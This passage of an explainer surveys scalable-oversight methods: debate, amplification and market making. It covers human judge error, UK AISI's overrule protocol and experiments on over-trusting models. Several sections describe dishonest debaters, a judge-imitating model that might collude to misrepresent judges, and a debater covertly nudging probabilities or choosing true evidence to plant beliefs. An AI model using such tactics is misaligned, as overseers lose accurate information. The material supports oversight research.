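An optimal *M* gives the answer that *H* would give, so it is right about step 0. If it is right about step *t* − 1, it is also right about step *t*. By induction it is right about every step up to the last, even though *H* never does more than ask three questions and apply a rule.

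A debate that followed the same breakdown would have to trace one chain of questions from step 2¹⁰⁰⁰ back to step 0, which would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds. In amplification, nobody traces the whole chain, because *H* handles one link at a time and trusts *M*'s three answers each time. Amplification thus gets from PSPACE to EXP by having *H* trust *M* more without checking any more than before.

### What pointers add

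A *pointer* is a short reference, like a web link, to a text of any length. The text may contain further pointers. *H* can pass on a pointer without reading the text it refers to.

With pointers, *H* can advance a machine one step at a time, however much memory the machine uses. *H* receives the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and one pointer each to the text on the left and right of the head. To move the head one cell to the right, *H* takes the first symbol from the right-hand text and adds the symbol the head is leaving to the left-hand text. *H* then gives the result to *M* and asks how the run ends. Apart from copying out the problem, each step takes a fixed amount of work, so the method covers every machine that eventually stops, which gives the class R.

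In a 2022 comment on the question *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, Irving wrote that "market making = R" is probably not the right theorem once the analysis includes practical obstacles, though he had no formal model of this intuition. One obstacle he named is the limited supply of human data, the same difficulty he had raised about rating large theories, where people can consider only a few statements together. He suggested that a better formal version of market making might reach a smaller complexity class and be more useful.

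His doubt is about using pointers in amplification, where *H* has to trust *M* about what lies behind them. Irving later described a protocol in which two competing provers use pointers, and an opponent can object to what lies behind one. The judge's work is bounded by a fixed polynomial in the question's length, and a dishonest prover cannot force an honest one to do much more work than it would against an honest opponent.

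### One list, three methods

Suppose again that the 1,024 numbers add up to 49,999 and the two halves add up to 25,000 and 24,999. Judge A can read any entry but can add only two numbers.

In a debate, A reads one entry after ten halvings. In amplification, A takes the role of *H*. If asked for the total, A asks *M* for the sums of the two halves and adds them. If asked for the sum of entries 17 and 18, A asks *M* for each entry. If asked for entry 17 alone, A reads it from the list. Training covers questions of every size, and A never has to follow any one question all the way down to single entries.

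Market making looks worse at first because, as a commenter pointed out, A has no reason to believe *Adv* about the sum of half the list. *Adv* would have to take A through all 1,023 additions one at a time. The commenter concluded that market making corresponds to NP, where someone must be able to check a complete solution, while debate needs a transcript that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

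Hubinger answered that *Adv* can quote *M*. Suppose A listens to only two kinds of argument:

- "The sum of this one-entry list is its entry."
- "The sum is *z*, because *M* predicts *x* for the first half and *y* for the second, and *x* + *y* = *z*."

If *M* predicts a total of 50,000 but predicts 25,000 and 24,999 for the halves, *Adv* shows A the two figures. A adds them and changes the answer to 49,999, so *M*'s prediction is wrong. *M* can avoid this only by predicting 49,999 from the start. By the same reasoning, *M* must be right about the halves, the quarters and so on down to single entries. After training, *M* can output the total immediately, without any argument.

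| Method | What A decides | What A takes on trust | What A must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Whether entry 17 is 40 | That an honest Bob would have challenged any false figure | How to read an entry and apply the rules of the debate |
| Amplification | The sum of two figures from *M* | Both figures | How to divide a list, add two numbers and read an entry |
| Market making | The total, after an argument that quotes *M* | Both figures | Which arguments to ignore, and how to add two numbers and read an entry |

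Trusting *M* is harmless at the optimum, where the figures are correct, but they may be wrong during training. If *M* wrongly gives 25,001 for the first half, A approves a total of 50,000, and training rewards *M* for the error until training on another question corrects the figure for that half. Another commenter noted that the chance of at least one mistake grows with the length of the chain. If *M* makes an independent mistake in one addition in a thousand, the chance that all 1,023 are right is only about 36 percent.

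Wrong answers can also support each other. A commenter imagined that *M* answers 8 when asked for 2 + 5, and 2 when asked for 8 − 5. *Adv* can defend each answer by quoting the other. With longer sums, a person might confirm that the two answers fit together without seeing that both are wrong. Amplification has the same weakness. Someone asked for 100 + 100 might ask a copy for 2 × 100. That copy might ask another copy for 100 + 100, which runs out of time and answers 150.

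Hubinger's two rules prevent this because each argument refers only to shorter lists. A half-trained *M* will probably be more accurate on short lists, so correct answers can spread from short lists to long ones. But both sides of the discussion recognised that, outside arithmetic, it is often unclear which of two questions is simpler.

Circular arguments are less of a problem in debate, since the judge sees the whole path of the argument and Bob can point out that it has returned to its starting point. If the circle is longer than the debate, the rules can deduct points from a debater for going deeper into a claim. An honest debater gets the points back on reaching something the judge can check, but one who argues in a circle keeps losing points because the argument never reaches anything checkable.

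One commenter argued that debate would also reach R if the judge could assume the debaters were right about all smaller questions. Hubinger replied that his proof derives this instead of assuming it, and that the same derivation fails for debate because a person can judge only debates of polynomial length.

Market making also may not settle on the truth at all. Suppose someone has tossed a very large number of coins and *H*, who can look at one at a time, has to estimate the number of heads. *H* counts the known heads and adds half the number of unknown coins, so each coin that *Adv* reveals moves the estimate by 0.5. If *M* outputs the true number at once, *Adv* gets no reward, but if *Adv* reveals one random coin per round, *M* can never quite predict the next estimate and *Adv* gets some reward every time. Hubinger answers that *Adv* must be *myopic*, meaning that it must choose the best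 argument against the current *M* and ignore how its own habits shape *M*'s predictions. The commenter who gave the example doubted that the proposed training would produce such an *Adv*. Hubinger agreed that ordinary training would not guarantee it and proposed inspecting the model's inner workings as well.

### A cracked bridge

Everyone agrees on what the entries of a list are and how to add them. A technical question can break down just as neatly and still end in something the judge cannot answer. Suppose inspectors have found a crack in a steel bridge, and the question is whether the repair can wait a year. Alice says that it can, and gives four reasons:

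- The crack is 10 mm long.
- Every 100,000 heavy lorries lengthen it by at most 1 mm.
- About 400,000 heavy lorries cross the bridge each year.
- The critical length for this crack is 30 mm.

The crack will therefore be at most 14 mm long in a year. Any judge can check that step, but Bob will dispute one of the four reasons instead.

He might say that the critical length is 12 mm. Alice means the length at which the crack would start to spread through the steel by itself, and Bob means the length at which the owner's rules require a repair. The judge now needs a definition, because the debaters dispute the meaning of a term. In the 2018 example about functors, the judge didn't need one because the debaters disputed only what followed from agreed premises. An engineering handbook could settle what "critical length" means, so the definition is the kind of knowledge that an advice string can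 hold.

Bob might instead say that the crack is 28 mm long and so could reach 32 mm within the year. The evidence is an ultrasound trace with two peaks. Alice says the second peak is an echo from the edge of the weld, and Bob says it marks the far end of the crack. The judge can see the whole trace but lacks an inspector's training. If a library of old traces from known cracks is enough to settle what such a peak means, a judge with the library has limited computation, because they could work out the answer with years of study, whereas a judge with only this trace has missing information.

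Finally, Bob might say that 2.5 million heavy lorries cross the bridge each year, which could lengthen the crack by 25 mm. The number of lorries is a contingent fact, meaning it could have been different, and the judge can't work it out from a definition or a skill. If nobody has counted the lorries, the judge is in the same position as Judge B, and no debate can guarantee the right verdict.

In a debate, the developer can see which question the dispute has ended on and send it to an engineer, an inspector or the traffic office. The developer has no such chance in amplification, because *M* learns to give the answers that *H* gives. If *H* can only guess what the trace shows, *M* learns to guess too, and a thousand copies of *H* cannot read the trace either. The developer would have to anticipate such questions and have inspectors answer them during training. In market making, *Adv* can try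 to teach *H* to read traces, but *H* then has to judge whether the lesson was sound, which may be as hard as reading the trace.

### Does the judge have to be able to check the whole breakdown?

Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that debate can be useful even if people cannot verify a complete breakdown of the question. It assumes that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation a person would accept of what is wrong with the argument. Defeaters are arguments too, so a bad defeater has its own defeater. The judge considers each new statement on its merits and decides whether it defeats the one before.

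In Demski's example, someone who has found a $100 bill asks what to do with it. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The second concedes. The judge has to know about Sally and the colleagues, but nobody has to divide the question into parts that a person can verify.

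Demski's judge, unlike Judge A, does not accept claims about large computations just because nobody has refuted them. Demski points out that the judge in ordinary debate does this on the assumption that at least one debater is honest. If A instead weighed Alice's figure for the first 512 entries on its merits, A would have no reason to believe it. Demski accepts that his version therefore reaches only NP. It could handle, for example, the problem of finding a short route through a set of cities, because a person who is given a route can add up the distances. The person might be so taken with a route described as "democratic" that they forget to do so, and the other debater's role is to remind them.

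One commenter said that this version would need an enormous number of debates to settle any question whose full explanation is exponentially long. Demski replied that he claimed only that it would work for problems with short explanations. For harder questions, he suggested first training debaters on those problems and then letting the judge consult them. The judge would then be trusting a model's answers again, as in amplification.

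Shah objected that Demski still relied on factored cognition. He argued that if every bad argument has a defeater and the debaters can find it, then an answer is right when the best objection to it has a good reply, which is itself a way to break the question down. Demski answered that the judge could verify such a breakdown only by knowing that the debaters had played perfectly. He also offered a counterexample. Suppose Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, but no evidence of this survives. "Fish" is then the correct answer to what he ate, but no tree of arguments supports it. Shah agreed that debate would not produce that answer. At best, it would lead to the conclusion that nobody can know, or to a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate.

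Shah eventually accepted that Demski's assumptions do not imply factored cognition in the usual sense. But he pointed out that if good arguments too have convincing defeaters, nothing in the debate distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones. Demski thought that convincing objections to almost anything probably exist. He still hoped that debaters in training would find honest objections more easily, but said the discussion had made him somewhat less confident in debate.

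In another reply, a commenter observed that even when a flaw has a simple description, the judge must also see that the description fits the argument. In the bridge example, "That peak is the far end of the crack" is a simple objection, but a judge who cannot read the trace doesn't know whether it is true. Demski's judge can do without a full breakdown but still needs the definition, skill or fact on which the objection depends.

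Even when someone could supply that knowledge, it may not be worth the cost. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making from forecasts to decisions of any kind. Copies of a model take turns offering information, which may add to or undermine what the others have said. At the end, a person estimates how much each contribution improved the decision, given everything said, and pays the copy that made it that amount minus the cost of producing it. In equilibrium, only the first copy speaks, and it chooses the message that looks most valuable among those the others cannot profitably challenge.

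That message may not be the best one. Suppose the bridge's owner plans to repair it now, but waiting would be better by one unit of value, and Alice's calculation would persuade the owner to wait. Another copy could reply at little cost that the second peak may be the end of the crack, and the owner would return to the original plan. A new scan would show that the peak is harmless, but it costs 100 units, so no copy would pay for it. The first copy can foresee this, so it never offers the calculation. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how much worse the outcome can be than it would be under the best available advice, based on what it would cost to defend that advice.

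## Human judges who answer wrongly or are shown selected truths

A judge who has the definition, skill or fact needed to answer a leaf question may still get it wrong. Suppose again that a clerk reads out the 1,024 numbers, and that each reading has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the judge asks for the same entry 11 times and takes the majority reading, the result is wrong less than one time in 3,000.

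Repetition does not remove a systematic error. A clerk who always reads entry 17 as 40 instead of 39 will say 40 all 11 times.

Alice can also mislead the judge through a clerk who never makes a mistake. For example, if the question is how large the entries usually are and Alice has the clerk read out only the ten largest, every answer is true but the judge will overestimate the rest.

### Random mistakes

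Even random mistakes have a cost if a single failed check decides the matter. Zhang and colleagues model a person who checks a prover's claim several times and rejects it at the first failure. Let *q* be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly, and *c* the lowest probability that the person does carry it out properly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

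1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

In the Coke and Pepsi test, *q* is 1/2. If Arthur never makes a mistake, seven rounds keep Marla's chance of passing by guessing below 1 percent. If he makes a mistake in one round in 20, he needs eight rounds. But if any mistake makes Marla fail the test, she has only a 66 percent chance of passing when she can taste the difference.

The figure *c* must hold for any answer the prover gives. If a prover can find a wording that Arthur always misreads, *c* is zero for that wording and the guarantee fails.

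Asking several people helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that human reviewers share biases, so their errors are correlated. Chen and colleagues also suggest rephrasing the question, which can help if the mistake depends on the wording.

### Letting Bob overrule the human

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats systematic human error as a separate research problem. The *Cognitive Science* page of its research agenda lists possible causes, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Under the usual theorems, the computation *M* would have to avoid these errors itself, for example by asking different questions. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, UK AISI calls this a lot to ask and proposes a weaker assumption.

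Let μ be a probability distribution over questions. The assumption is that people answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ, although nobody needs to know which ones. The debate then has two additional rules:

1. Bob chooses a set *R* of questions. A question drawn from μ may fall in *R* with probability at most ε.
2. If the debate consults the human on a question in *R*, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

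Suppose that Alice's claim is false, meaning that *M* would reject it if people made no mistakes. Bob can let *R* be exactly the set of questions that people get wrong, which is small enough by assumption. He replaces each wrong answer with the right one, so the debate runs as if people made no mistakes, and Bob wins. Therefore, if Alice can win no matter which set Bob chooses, her claim must be true.

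A dishonest Bob can use the same power to replace correct answers with false ones, so Alice can defend a true claim only if her argument survives any errors that fit within ε. UK AISI concludes that, when the debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when there is an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

Suppose the clerk's 1,024 readings add up to 50,000, each entry is between 0 and 99, and all entries are equally likely under μ. If ε is 0.1 percent, Bob may overwrite one entry. Alice loses if she claims that the total is exactly 50,000, because Bob can change the clerk's reading for entry 17 from 40 to 39. If she claims that the total is at least 49,900, she wins, because Bob can lower the total by at most 99, to 49,901.

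Alice would lose the exact claim even if the clerk had read every entry correctly and the total were 50,000. A win for Bob therefore shows only that the claim depends on too few answers, so the developer should treat the question as unsettled.

Writing down *R* would require a yes or a no for every possible question. UK AISI avoids this with a form of cross-examination:

1. Bob sees the question under debate, and the developer saves a copy of him, called Cliff.
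2. The judge draws sample questions from μ and asks Cliff whether he would overrule the human on each. The developer restores the saved copy before every question, so Cliff cannot adapt his answers.
3. If Cliff does not claim too many questions, Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they reach a question for the human, a fresh Cliff says whether Bob may overwrite the answer.

Cliff may have to work out a lot before the debate starts. UK AISI considers building him up gradually during the debate, but does not know how, because different branches of an argument can lead to overlapping questions for the human. It is also unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power and Bob can choose only sets that are easy to describe.

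### Everyday questions and debaters' questions

The assumption means little until someone specifies μ. Suppose people correctly answer 99 percent of the questions they meet in ordinary life. During training, debaters look for questions that help them win, and these may be very strange. All of them could fall within the 1 percent that people get wrong, so a human judge could be wrong in every debate.

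Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar effect in research done by AI systems. Training rewards work that looks correct to people, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones people do not notice.

Alternatively, μ can be the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the human. A developer can observe this distribution by running the debaters, whereas the everyday distribution may be unknown. The human's error rate is an assumption under either choice of μ. With this choice, the assumption concerns unfamiliar questions, and daily experience provides little evidence of how accurately people answer them.

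The choice of μ also determines how much Bob can overwrite. In the debate about the cracked bridge, questions about ultrasound traces make up far less than 1 percent of the questions people are asked in ordinary life. If μ is the everyday distribution and ε is 1 percent, Bob may overrule the inspectors on every trace, so Alice could never establish anything that depends on one.

### The halting objection

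The researcher Wei Dai raised a more extreme form of this difficulty in a comment on UK AISI's post. Dai's example replaces the human with an oracle that knows whether any given program eventually stops. The question is whether a program *T* stops, and μ makes all programs equally likely. Bob can put every program whose behaviour bears on *T* into *R*, because these are a tiny fraction of all programs. If programs are 1,000 bits long and ε is 1 percent, he may overwrite the answers for about 10²⁹⁹ of them. Alice loses unless she can prove whether *T* stops without using the oracle.

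The objection does not affect soundness, since Bob still defeats every false claim, but it suggests that the protocol could reject nearly every true claim for which Alice needs the human's help. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was and asked whether Bob chooses *R* after seeing the question. He does in the version with Cliff. Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the post, replied to Dai's other question, about ε, but not to the analogy.

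Making Bob choose *R* before he learns the question might fix this. An honest Bob with unlimited computing power would lose nothing, because the set of questions that people get wrong does not depend on what is under debate. A dishonest Bob could no longer aim at *T*. But a Bob with realistic limits would have to work out people's errors on every subject in advance, which is even harder than what Cliff already has to do under the protocol.

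Many human questions can also be answered from several kinds of evidence, whereas in the halting example, often no other information can replace the answer for one program. An engineer, for instance, can estimate a crack's length from an ultrasound trace, an X-ray or a cut through the metal. Such alternatives help Alice only if Bob cannot overwrite all of them, which again depends on μ.

Chen and colleagues' robust computations avoid this problem because their ε is a fraction of the answers used in one computation. Under UK AISI's assumption, every answer in a computation could be wrong if the questions are rare enough under μ.

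### How to find ε

A developer who knew μ and the correct answers could easily measure the error rate. A person who is wrong on more than 1 percent of questions has less than a 5 percent chance of answering 300 randomly drawn questions without a mistake. Dai also asked how anyone could measure the error rate without a source of correct answers.

One of the two approaches Irving suggested is for the developer to compare ordinary judges with teams that have more expertise and more time, since such teams can produce better answers to some questions. This requires knowing μ, which Irving called hard. The comparison also would not reveal any mistake that the experts share with the judges.

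The other approach is to raise ε until the protocol starts to prevent useful work, then lower it a little. Irving said this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the developer can guard against while still getting useful work done, but people's actual error rate may be higher.

A single value of ε also leaves out a lot of variation. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, noted that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation biases their answers in a predictable direction.

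*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes a similar assumption about human input. It requires human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, to reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that actually reach a judge. It expects random errors to wash out over the course of training, which leaves two claims for a developer to establish:

- People's systematic error, measured against reality, stays below some bound.
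- The imitation's systematic error, measured against people's judgments, does too.

Trial debates in mathematics, where the correct answers are known, could support the first claim. But accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers, and people may have biases that nobody has identified. The sketch also does not specify how much error would be acceptable. For the second claim, the main danger is that the model imitating the judges deliberately misrepresents them, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

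The sketch covers only questions about AI research and excludes those that depend on values, because it predicts less systematic bias in answers to research questions. It still predicts that good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the case. Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the sketch, are less hopeful about research questions. For example, experts can disagree about how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the safety of a different model, even after a debate has isolated that question. Breaking the problem down is still useful if the remaining questions are easier to judge than the original one, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often they are.

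### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

Experiments suggest how human judges go wrong. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed those conversations. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they sent none.

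Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the others, getting about 55 right. A model gets 70 percent right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the 40 they know and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, the total is 40 + 42 = 82. The person has supplied information that the model lacked, but has not caught any mistakes on questions they could not already answer. As models improve, there are fewer questions that the person can answer and the model gets wrong, and this kind of oversight amounts to trusting the model.

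The message counts are only indirect evidence for this explanation, because people may have talked longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on a second test, where prior knowledge could not have helped. That test asked about long stories that people had no time to finish.

They also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered two-option questions after talking with GPT-3.5, an older language model. Half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who didn't see the arguments were right 69 percent of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who did were right 73 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model.

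The main experiment gave 106 people more time. Each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, were told that it was usually correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions on what to investigate. Those with suggestions were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

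Doing research increased participants' average confidence in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and considered only 39 percent of those suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

Averaging over more judges like these would not remove the shift towards the model's wrong answers, so the shift resembles the clerk's fixed misreading rather than random noise. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods. Their judges never saw a multi-round debate, in which an opponent could have pointed out what the judges' searches had missed.

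### Correct verdicts with something extra

In Holland and colleagues' model of selection, the verdict can be correct and the judge can still come away with beliefs that a debater chose. Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. She may also want the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, a question that nobody has asked the judge to decide. Holland and colleagues write her combined objective as

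*U* = Φ + λΨ

where Φ is her success at the task, such as winning the debate, Ψ is her success at the hidden aim, and λ is how much she values the hidden aim. Many different arguments may win the debate, and she can choose among them to increase Ψ.

In Holland and colleagues' main example, Ψ is the *mutual information* between the hidden fact and what the judge sees, given the question. This is the average number of bits by which the debate reduces uncertainty about the hidden fact. They illustrate it with a search problem, which also works for the bridge. Suppose 40 beams are cracked and any one of them proves that the bridge is unsafe. If neglect was the cause, 30 of them are in the north half and 10 in the south, and if it was not, the numbers are reversed.

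If Alice shows the first cracked beam she finds in a random search, it comes from the north half with probability 3/4 if the cause was neglect and 1/4 otherwise. A judge who initially considers the two causes equally likely has one bit of uncertainty, and the beam's position removes about 0.19 bits of it. If Alice knows the cause, she can convey the whole bit by showing a cracked beam from the north half for neglect and one from the south half otherwise, so the verdict is always correct.

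Alice can also mislead the judge with true evidence by showing a northern beam regardless of the cause. A judge who assumes she picked it at random will raise the probability of neglect from 50 to 75 percent. But her choice no longer depends on the cause, so the mutual information is zero. Mutual information measures what a debate reveals about a hidden fact, so it can miss a false impression. Holland and colleagues mention an alternative that scores how close the judge's beliefs come to those the debater wants, but their theorems cover only disclosure.

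Bob has little reason to correct the impression, because showing the judge a southern beam gains him nothing in the debate about safety. Under zero-sum scoring, the debaters compete only on the question the judge decides.

### Small nudges over many rounds

Holland and colleagues prove their main results for the doubly-efficient protocol in which human answers vary. The judge's test of Alice's stated probabilities allows for small errors, so she can add a small amount Δ to every probability if the hidden fact is true and subtract Δ if it is false. With *K* = 1, changes of up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, hardly affect the result. If the computation outputs yes 80 percent of the time, Alice wins between 78.7 and 81.3 percent of debates against an honest Bob.

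The nudges slightly change how often the transcript records a yes. One step reveals almost nothing, but over *T* steps the disclosure is at least on the order of

*h* · min(1, Δ²*T*)

where *h* is the initial uncertainty about the hidden fact, in bits. Disclosure thus grows in proportion to the number of steps until it reaches a substantial share of *h*. For nudges of 1/2,400, Δ²*T* reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. Halving the nudge makes this take four times as long. The result assumes that the hidden fact is uncertain at the start and that every step's outcome is uncertain too, with a probability between 1 and 99 percent.

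The measure counts what the transcript contains, whether or not the judge notices it. A judge with limited time will probably miss a pattern of tiny shifts across millions of steps, but another program might find it in stored transcripts.

To limit this, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge either a single error or the average of Alice's errors over the last *W* steps. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long window, but nudges in one direction do not. When *K* = 1, the check catches steady nudges of at least 1/(150√*W*), so a window of 256 steps is enough to catch nudges of 1/2,400. An Alice who nudges this much wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least three in five.

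The judge has to sample every step in the window. If people answer a question at each of the 256 steps, one challenge takes more than 11 billion answers with the published constants. Alice can also use smaller nudges, which take longer to reveal the same amount.

The theorem covers only nudges that go in the same direction. Alice could nudge upwards on odd-numbered steps and downwards on even-numbered ones if the hidden fact is true, and do the reverse if it is false. Her errors would average out over the window, but a reader who knew the code could still recover the fact. Holland and colleagues therefore do not claim that the check keeps transcripts confidential. The check also does nothing about the choice of beam, because showing a northern beam involves no error to measure.

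The debate safety case acknowledges that a debate on whether an AI-written research paper contains untrue claims may miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. It therefore also calls for debates about the individual steps of the research, but says they would probably reduce the risk only somewhat, because steps that look harmless one at a time can still add up to a misleading paper.
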